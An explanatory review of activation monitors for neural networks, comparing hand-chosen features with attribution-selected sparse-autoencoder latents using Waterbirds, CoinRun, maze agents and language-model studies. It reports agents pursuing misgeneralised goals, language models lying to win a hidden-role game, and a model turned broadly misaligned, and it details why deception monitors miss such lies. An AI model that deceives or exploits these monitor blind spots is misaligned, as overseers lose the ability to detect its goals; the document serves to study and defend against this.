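# Hand-labelled and attribution-discovered features for monitoring goals and shortcuts in neural networks

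## What does it mean to monitor a network's goals and shortcuts?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. An activation monitor is a much smaller program that reads some of those numbers while the network runs and raises an alarm when they match a pattern the monitor's builders worry about. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that developers already use probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) as safety monitors.

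Monitoring a network requires choosing which of its many thousands of measurable patterns to track. People can pick patterns by hand that look like the concept they care about, or they can use an attribution method, which ranks patterns by how much each appears to influence an output. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two for monitoring a network's goals. The evidence comes from related work, mostly repairs of image classifiers and experiments that strengthen or weaken a pattern to see how the network's behaviour changes, along with a few small detection studies.

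### Shortcuts and misplaced goals

A network can score well without using the rule its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which makes such a rule easy to see. They pasted cut-out photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier trained on this set reached 97.3% average accuracy on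 test images with the same mix. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest among the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%. Researchers still use the dataset as a benchmark, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

Ordinary testing has trouble exposing this. If the test images come from the same source as the training images, bird and background nearly always agree, so a rule about water scores almost as well as a rule about birds. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

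Unlike a bird classifier, a system that acts can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a game-playing program, or agent, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

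This is goal misgeneralisation: in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for. An agent that got stuck or died would show a failure of capability instead. Langosco and colleagues also formalise the idea by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through the game. In the first, the agent is optimising some reward function, and in the second, it is only executing a fixed set of responses. If the reward is low and the first explanation fits better, the goal has misgeneralised. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable outside small environments, so in practice "goal" here means the objective that the behaviour appears to serve.

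Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, so the wrong goal depended on the coin almost always being at the end of the level during training. The agent also learned different wrong goals in its two outputs, a policy that selects the next move and a value estimate that predicts future reward. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and peaked just before the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned something like "move right" and the value estimate something like "reach the wall", so anyone who wants to monitor this agent's goal first has to specify which output they mean.

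In both cases, we can distinguish two kinds of internal pattern. A goal feature carries information the network is meant to use, such as the bird's shape or the coin's position. A shortcut feature carries a cue that predicted success in training but that the network isn't meant to rely on, such as open water or the end wall.

### From activations to an alarm

Here, a feature is any measurable pattern in a network's activations. It can be a single neuron, a direction, or a channel in an image network, which applies one small detector at every position in the image. A direction is defined by a fixed list of weights *w*, one for each activation in a layer. If *h* is the list of activations, the feature's value is *w · h*, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight.

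Much recent work on language models takes its features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that researchers train separately on the network's activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe SAEs as rewriting activations as sparse combinations of thousands of latent features. Leaving aside a constant, this amounts to

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

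where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *z* is how active that latent is on the present input. "Sparse" means that nearly all the *z* values are zero at any one time, which gives a person some hope of working out what the few active ones stand for. Training gives a latent an index number and no name.

The sum is also only approximate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with 16,384 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The rebuilt activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A monitor that reads only latents has no access to the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't rebuild.

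Suppose a team wants to flag images that the bird classifier is identifying by their background. The team first chooses its features, say five channels that respond to open water or forest. It then combines the five readings into a single score, most simply a weighted sum, with weights either fixed in advance or fitted to labelled examples. The monitor flags every image whose score is above a threshold the team picks. Better weights or a better threshold can turn a mediocre monitor into a good one, but neither can add information that the five channels lack, which is why the choice of features matters so much.

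To measure how well the alarm works, the team needs cases with known answers. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background decided the answer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Bird decided the answer | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 95 out of 950, or 10%. Even at that rate, 95 of the 135 alarms are false, because harmless cases are much more common than real ones.

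Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the monitor flags more real cases and more harmless ones. AUROC (the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other at every threshold) summarises the scores without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two real cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the real case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every real case scores above every harmless one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many real cases when the threshold is set to allow very few false positives. Changing the features also changes the scores, so the team has to set the threshold again.

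The row labels are the hardest part of the table to fill in because they require knowing whether the background decided the answer. One way to find out is to paste the same bird onto a different background and see whether the answer changes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses an equivalent test for language models that are given a hint with a question. It determines the true label by comparing runs with and without the hint. Each monitor, including a probe on activations, receives only the run with the hint and must produce a score between 0 and 1 for whether the model relied on it, which is much harder than detecting that a hint was present.

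### Presence and reliance

A concept is present in a network if one can read it from the activations, and the network relies on the concept if the output depends on it. A concept can be present even when the network barely relies on it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which the background of every training image matched the bird's habitat. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without further training. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as it could have, but the background had outweighed them in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its class scores were roughly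 the sum of a contribution from the bird and a larger one from the background, which helps explain why removing the background let the bird determine the prediction. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may have supplied some of the knowledge about birds.

In a harsher test, the same researchers stacked two pictures in one image, a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress, and made the digit match the label in every training image. On images where the digit and garment disagreed, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a logistic regression on its last convolutional layer could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. When cars and trucks replaced the clothing and the digit still matched every training label, the harder feature, car versus truck, was no longer easy to recover. In less extreme cases, networks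 often seem to learn the intended features despite the shortcut. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that, on several image and text problems, ordinary training learns those features about as well as methods designed to suppress shortcuts.

For the network that scored 38.4%, a goal monitor built on bird-shape features would have given a strong reading on the images the network got wrong. That reading would have been accurate, since the bird was there and the network had detected it, but it would not have shown what decided the network's answer. CoinRun poses the same difficulty. The person who sets up a goal monitor wants to know what the agent will do when the coin is no longer by the wall, but on the training levels the two appear together.

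Most activation monitors still measure presence, largely because it is easier to measure than reliance. A probe needs labelled examples and their activations, whereas showing reliance means changing something inside the network or in its input and running the network again. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from presence.

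The usual tests of whether a network relies on a feature are ablation, which removes the feature's contribution, and steering, which adds to it. A third option is to replace the feature's reading on one input with its reading on another. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures reliance by the average change in output after such swaps. It calls a direction causally inert if the change is close to zero, and uses the term "dead weight" when a probe relies heavily on an inert direction.

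Tiwari and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in a truth probe. They instructed Gemma to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked the SAE latents once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. The experiment used one model and one main probe, and it covered only answers to factual questions, so it did not directly test a goal monitor.

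*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that a probe can score well above chance on a direction the model does not use. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not change behaviour, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper does not propose a general cut-off from only three models, which seems right.

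Presence monitors can still be useful. A feature that the network never uses can correlate with the behaviour of interest, and that correlation is enough for an alarm while it lasts. Relying on correlation is a problem for detecting goal misgeneralisation, though, because goal misgeneralisation involves correlations that stop holding.

### Finding a feature and naming it

A feature can be both hand-labelled and attribution-discovered, because the first term describes how it was named and the second how it was found. Researchers can also find features by browsing the inputs that activate them most strongly, or by comparing two groups of examples and keeping the features whose activity differs most. Guo and colleagues include correlations, differences between class averages and statistical tests on each latent in this second family of methods. Neither procedure tests whether a feature affects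 the network's output. Attribution is meant to test this, by using gradients to estimate how much an output would change if the feature changed.

The other question is who decides what the feature means. It may be a person looking at examples, a language model that writes a caption for them, or nobody. Tiwari and colleagues could rank and ablate their latents without naming any of them.

Procedures can combine attribution with hand-labelling. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an earlier CoinRun agent that had also trained with the coin at the end of each level. They used a method that reduces a layer's many channels to a few combinations, and applied it once to the activations and once to attributions for the value estimate. When they asked for only a few features, the attribution version usually gave more salient ones. They explained that attribution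 also takes account of whether a neuron's response matters. In both cases, people then looked at example images and wrote labels such as "Coin", "Buzzsaw obstacle" and "Enemy moving left". A monitor could therefore use features that were both discovered by attribution and labelled by hand.

They also tested one of the labels. After they edited the network to erase the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. This is good evidence that the network relies on the feature and that its label is sensible. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, it lost 32.20% of levels to them, so it evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A monitor that tracked only the named feature would not cover those.

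The "Coin" label has a different weakness. In that version of the game, a small square in the top left corner of the screen shows the agent's horizontal speed. The coin feature also responded strongly to this square when it was white, which meant the agent was moving right at full speed. A monitor that added up the feature's activity over the whole screen would therefore mix the intended goal with something very close to the proxy that Langosco and colleagues later found in their own agents. Attribution could not have determined what to call the feature, and the person who called it "Coin" was right about most of what it detects. A hand-labelled set and an attribution-discovered one may differ in how their features were found, how they were named, or both, so a gap in performance could come from either.

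## How are features chosen by hand, and what does that get right and wrong?

To choose features by hand, a person starts with a concept, such as a coin or a lie, and looks for something inside the network that matches it. The search method affects which mistakes they are likely to make.

### Three procedures

The most direct method is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name what they have in common. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the researchers ran a few thousand frames of CoinRun play through their agent's network and compressed the 32 channels of one layer into 16 directions. For each direction, they cut out the image patches where activation was strongest, limiting the number from any one screen position so that the examples would vary. Some of the labels they then wrote are definite, such as "Coin" and "Step", and others are tentative, such as "Left end of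 platform or bottom/right of screen?". A team building a monitor would keep the features whose labels match the concept it wants to monitor.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead the person labelling it. Jacob Hilton, who led that work, explained why in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). One of his team's features was labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and buzzsaws appeared in all of its example patches. During play, the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Suppose a feature reads 1.0 for a platform and an extra 0.2 if there is also a buzzsaw. Its highest readings will all come from frames with a buzzsaw, even though it mainly detects platforms.

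People also disagree about whether a feature has a clear meaning at all. The same team trained agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers independently scored how interpretable each agent's features were. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. For one trained on 100,000 levels, the ratings were 91.25% and 70%. The team called the scoring subjective and noisy. It suspected that networks develop interpretable features only when their training is varied enough, but considered this highly unproven.

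Features in large language models have often been labelled already, so a second procedure is to search the labels. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their labels. They searched the labels of about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and kept the matches. This is much faster than inspecting examples, but it relies on the labels, which in this case a language model had written, and a label can leave out much of what activates a latent. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a stress test of SAE features by Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), gives an example in its title.

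The third procedure starts with examples and doesn't need an existing feature. A person collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't, runs the network on both groups and subtracts one average from the other:

*d* = (average of *h* with the concept) − (average of *h* without it)

The result is a difference-of-means direction, *d*, and the monitor's reading on a new input is *d · h*, where *h* is the layer's activation vector for that input. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average 3 and 1 on inputs with the concept and 1 and 1 on inputs without it. Then *d* is (2, 0), and the monitor ignores the second activation.

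In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used only one example in each group. Their agent moves through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. They recorded the network's activations on a maze with the cheese and subtracted its activations on the same maze without it. The walls and the agent's position were identical, so only the cheese could account for the difference. In 100 test mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent much more likely to do so. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, so a monitor that used it would probably miss cheese elsewhere.

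Real examples rarely differ in only one respect. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and separated the cases in which it made the trade from those in which it refused. They then looked for the SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two groups. Selecting existing latents this way depends on the choice of examples, just as building a new direction does. The top latents had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". They interpret this as a sign that the latents capture ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that the latents reflect trading itself, since the model traded in one group and not in the other. In that case, they would also respond to legal trades.

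### The case for choosing by hand

The best argument for choosing features by hand is that people can fix the concept before they see any results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The paper first names two concepts that the agent might use to plan, the squares it will step onto later and the directions in which it will push boxes. It then trains probes for these concepts on each of the network's three layers, from five random starting points, and includes a comparison to check whether the agent represents the concepts or the probes compute them. If the probes had failed, the hypothesis would have failed too, and nobody could have quietly replaced it with a concept that happened to fit.

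When a team searches a large dictionary for a useful latent, some useless ones will probably pass its test by chance. Suppose the team has five real cases and five harmless ones, and looks for a latent that activates more strongly on every real case than on any harmless one. A useless latent has a 1 in 252 chance of passing, so about 65 of 16,384 useless latents would pass. If the team had named four latents in advance, the expected number of chance passes would be about 0.016. These figures ignore ties, which are common in practice because most latents are zero on most inputs, but a team that searches the whole dictionary still needs far more evidence than one that starts with a short list.

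A short list of features also has practical advantages. A person can study each feature closely, and setting the monitor's weights takes fewer labelled cases. Alarms are easier to explain. If a feature that tracks an object raises an alarm, the operator can check whether the object is there, but there is little to check when the alarm comes from a weighted sum of several hundred unnamed latents.

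Choosing features by hand works best when people already know which concepts matter. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small agent that has to work out, from feedback, which shapes belong in which buckets. Because the researchers knew the possible rules, they could compare SAE latents with them directly, and they found individual latents that matched particular actions under particular rules. The paper stresses that this was a controlled task with known structure. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a language model might represent when it deceives someone.

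### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze study is the clearest example of people picking out goal features by hand. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on mazes in which the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple classifier using only three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

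To find where the network represented the cheese's position, they looked at a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, and each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. They compared the grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and picked out by eye 11 channels in which a patch of high activation moved with the cheese.

They then tested these channels by replacing their readings with those from a different maze. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mostly by carrying the position of the cheese, although they also carry some other information about the maze.

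A broader test, which averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, gave weaker results. Swaps from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% for swaps that kept the cheese in the same place. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The chosen channels mattered more than random ones, but most of their effect remained even when the cheese's position stayed the same. The average may understate their importance, since it weights a change at a fork the same as a change in a corridor. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tended to pick channels that have large effects on the agent's actions.

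The researchers could also change the agent's path by editing the channels. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner. To score the edits, the researchers removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the shortest path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels.

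These experiments used steering and swapping, and none used the channels to raise alarms. The channels would probably locate the cheese well but monitor the agent's goal less well, because they would presumably still mark the cheese when the agent ignored it. Bird-shape features in Waterbirds have the same weakness.

The corner is harder to look for than the cheese because it is always present and never moves. Mini and colleagues identified no channels for it. Instead, they took the difference in activations between each maze and a version altered so that the agent could get further into the top-right corner. Adding the resulting direction made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. A team that relied on the 11 channels would have decent features for the intended goal but none for the shortcut.

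### Latents with deception in their names

Choosing latents by name went much worse in *The Secret Agenda*. DeLeeuw and colleagues wanted to make language models lie at a known moment, so they adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. They wrote the earlier rounds and brought the model in at round six as the secret leader of one side, just as other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the researchers prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, although they ran some only a few times.

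They looked for the named latents in Gemma 2. Four of them were inactive in most of the lies:

| Latent | Machine-written label |
|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts |

Only latent 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The paper doesn't report how many transcripts were tested, so "most" can't be converted into a miss rate. The figure of 38 models applies to the lying, not the latents. The appendix also lists 14971 and 1741 among latents that were "consistently flagged", without explaining whether this means they were active or kept coming up in searches.

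One possible explanation is that most of the labels seem to describe what a text is about, such as misinformation in the news. A model that lies in this game writes something like "I am a Liberal", which isn't about deception, so a latent could respond to every article about fraud but not to that sentence. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the network spreads deception across many features.

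The result is a good reason not to trust the labels in a catalogue. It is much weaker evidence about careful human inspection, because the team chose latents by keyword and a machine had written the labels. A person who first looked at how each latent responds to a model's own lies could have rejected these four before they went into a monitor. Latent 5665 might also fail that inspection, because the game revolves around secret roles and a latent for secrecy might be just as active when a model tells the truth.

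DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features picked by label, in a version of the game that replaced political parties with snails and slugs. Turning individual deception features all the way down didn't stop the model from lying about its side. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool seems to have worked. Turning three features down together occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have. These experiments test whether the model relies on a feature, so a feature could fail them and still be a usable detector.

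### Looking for a coin feature that may not exist

A more basic problem with choosing features by hand is that the network may have no feature for the concept. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible case in CoinRun. Its agent, like those of Langosco and colleagues, ran past coins that weren't at the end of the level. The agent was supposed to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. When uncertainty about its next move triggered the requests, it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

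Trinh and colleagues trained two small programs, on levels with moved coins, to choose at each step whether to follow the agent or the expert. One program received the game screen as input, and the other received only the agent's internal activations. Both performed extremely well. The screen program called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The activation program called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call the expert near ledges, apparently regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's activations don't represent the coin at all.

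That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because it didn't include a probe trained to detect the coin. The second program was rewarded for getting the agent to the coin, so it didn't need to detect the coin if another strategy worked. Many of its training levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking for help near ledges worked very well. The activations may have contained information about the coin that the program never needed. They also seem to have come from near the end of the network, whereas *Understanding RL Vision* found its "Coin" feature in the third of five convolutional layers. A network could detect a coin in an early layer and discard the information in a later one.

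Earlier evidence is mixed. jbkjr and Langosco took the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision*, which has a feature labelled "Coin", and ran it on levels with moved coins. The agent ignored the coins, as their own agents had. The researchers then searched for features again, using frames from such levels. Coins appeared in the examples for several features, often with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. They described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

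Hilton noted in his comment that the modified levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the squares that show the agent's speed, so the coin's position was not the only change. He added that the team had used the modified levels to decide which features were important enough to display, so a coin feature could have been present but ranked too low to appear. These experiments make it doubtful that the agents had a clean coin feature that worked everywhere, but they don't show whether the agents had any information about the coin.

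If the agent has no coin feature, a person who looks for one should find nothing, which would be useful to know because an agent that can't represent the coin can't be pursuing it. The greater danger is finding the wrong feature and labelling it "Coin". The examples that most strongly activate an end-wall feature would probably also contain coins, since the two always appear together in training. Examples from levels where the coin is away from the end wall would help to tell the two features apart.

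Failing to find a coin feature is good evidence that an agent lacks one only if the same search would have found a feature that was there. One way to check is to try the search on an agent that goes for the coin wherever it is, since that agent must detect the coin somehow. *coinrun videos* includes recordings of such an agent, which trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level. Similarly, maze agents that trained with the cheese only in the top-right square, or only in the top-right two-by-two block, didn't pursue cheese far from the corner, whereas agents trained on larger areas did. If people can find a coin feature in the coin-seeking agent but not in one that trained with the coin only at the end of the level, they have much better reason to think the second agent lacks one.

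## How do attribution methods select features?

An attribution method starts from something the network has already done and estimates how much each feature contributed to it, whereas a person who chooses features by hand has to know what to look for. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the whole procedure for large language models and tries it on two of them. One had become broadly misaligned after extra training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

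### The effect of removing one feature

When a model responds to a prompt with a completion that shows the bad behaviour, researchers can use mean ablation to test whether a latent helped cause it. They replace the latent's activation with its average over a large set of prompts, recompute the later layers, and check whether the completion has become less likely.

Let *h* be the activations at one token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, *h̄* their average over the large set, and *d* the latent's direction, with length 1. The latent's reading is *x* = *h · d* and its average reading is *x̄* = *h̄ · d*. The output is the log loss *L*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion, so a less likely completion has a higher loss. The exact effect of removing the latent is

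Δ*L* = *L*(*x̄*) − *L*(*x*)

If removing the latent cuts the completion's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, so Δ*L* is 0.223. A positive Δ*L* means the latent helped produce the completion.

This version leaves out the SAE's encoder, which determines whether a latent is active. A latent that the encoder sets to zero can still have a non-zero *h · d* and so get a score. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the latents' own activations, and separately scores the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A monitor built from the selected latents should read the same quantity that was used to score them.

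Measuring Δ*L* for every latent takes a lot of compute because each latent needs its own run of the network. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. Their first case study had 70 completions, so measuring every latent would have taken 140 million runs, even if each run ablated the latent at every token at once. The same problem arises with other features, such as neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

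### A gradient in place of two million runs

The usual shortcut is to treat the loss as a straight line. Its slope at the current reading, *L*′(*x*), is the rate at which the loss changes as the reading increases slightly. If the slope stayed the same all the way to the average reading, the loss there would be

*L*(*x̄*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *L*′(*x*)(*x̄* − *x*)

Subtracting *L*(*x*) from both sides, and swapping the order inside the bracket, gives

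Δ*L* ≈ −*L*′(*x*)(*x* − *x̄*)

Researchers don't have to work out *L*′(*x*) separately for each latent. A backward pass, the calculation that networks already use in training, gives the slope of the loss for every activation at once. Call this list of slopes *g*. Moving the activations one unit along *d* changes the loss at a rate of *g · d*, so the latent's attribution score is

attribution = −(*g · d*) × ((*h* − *h̄*) *· d*)

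One forward pass and one backward pass supply *h* and *g* at every token. After that, each latent costs only some multiplication and addition.

The score has two factors and a minus sign, which give four cases:

| Slope *g · d* | Reading | Attribution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Above average | Positive | The latent favours the completion and is unusually active |
| Positive | Above average | Negative | The latent opposes the completion and is unusually active |
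| Negative | Below average | Negative | The latent favours the completion but is unusually quiet |
| Positive | Below average | Positive | The latent opposes the completion but is unusually quiet |

The minus sign is there because a feature that favours the completion lowers the loss. As in the last row, a latent can earn a high score because its reading is low. A monitor using that latent should treat a low reading as the warning sign.

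### Three latents and three rankings

The distance from the average and the slope can each give a misleading ranking on their own. The figures here are invented:

| Latent | Distance from average | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| C | 8 | −0.005 | 0.04 |

Attribution ranks A first. The gradient alone ranks B first because the loss is 16 times as sensitive to B as to A, but B contributed little because it was barely active on this prompt. Activation difference ranks C first because C was far above its average, although the completion hardly depended on it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly say that the gradient is better for finding latents that could push a model towards a completion, while attribution is better for finding those that did.

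Guo and colleagues report a real case that resembles C. They had Gemma-2-9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked its latents with a statistical method that uses only activations and outputs. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so the latent had been lowering it. Gradients from a single backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is.

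### The full procedure

One completion contains much besides the behaviour of interest, such as its grammar and its topic. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compare two completions of the same prompt:

1. Find prompts that sometimes lead the model to show the behaviour and sometimes don't. Sample completions until each prompt has one of each kind.
2. Run the model on the prompt and each completion, and do a backward pass from that completion's log loss.
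3. Score every latent at every token of the prompt, once for each completion.
4. Average each latent's scores over the prompt's tokens.
5. Subtract the score for the completion without the behaviour from the score for the completion with it.
6. Average the differences over all the pairs, rank the latents, and keep the top *k*.

They used 35 pairs for the model trained on bad health information, 148 pairs for the other model, and a *k* of 100 for both. The first model needed only 70 forward and 70 backward passes. They then steered the models with the selected latents to check separately that the latents affect the behaviour.

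A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt don't depend on what it writes afterwards. Both completions in a pair therefore share the same *h*, and the difference in step 5 comes entirely from the gradients. At each token it is

−((*g*₁ − *g*₀) *· d*) × ((*h* − *h̄*) *· d*)

where *g*₁ belongs to the completion with the behaviour and *g*₀ to the one without it. A latent scores highly if it is unusually active on the prompt and favours the bad completion over the good one.

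A monitor that reads the selected latents only on the prompt therefore gets the same readings whichever completion the model writes. At best, it can flag prompts that make the behaviour likely. To tell the two completions apart, it has to read the latents while the model is writing, but the selection procedure never scored them at that stage. The procedure also assigns no score to a latent that becomes active only partway through the answer.

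### What each choice decides

The target output determines what counts as influence. If the target is the loss on a whole completion, any latent that made the text likely can score highly, including latents for its tone. Marks and colleagues use a narrower target in one example. For the input "The teacher", the target is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", so only latents that affect the choice between the two verbs score highly.

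In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the wrong answer's output score minus the right answer's to find latents involved in factual errors. They multiply each latent's activation by its direct contribution to that difference. This avoids the backward pass but omits the latent's effects through later layers. They keep the top 100 of 131,072 latents and train a linear probe on them to detect the errors.

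In CoinRun, the policy and the value estimate had learned different wrong goals, so the choice of attribution target could change which one a team finds. Attribution to the value estimate would probably favour features for the end wall, but attribution to the policy might not.

The baseline, the value that replaces a feature's current activation, determines which features can score. Suppose a latent's activation is 5 on every prompt. If the baseline is its average, the difference is zero, so its attribution is zero however much the network relies on it. With a baseline of zero, which Marks and colleagues use when they have only one input, the difference is 5. An average baseline can therefore miss shortcuts that are always present. For example, a feature that marked the top-right corner identically in every maze would score zero against its average over mazes. The baseline can also come from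 a contrasting input, such as "The teachers" for "The teacher", in which case only features that differ between the two inputs can score.

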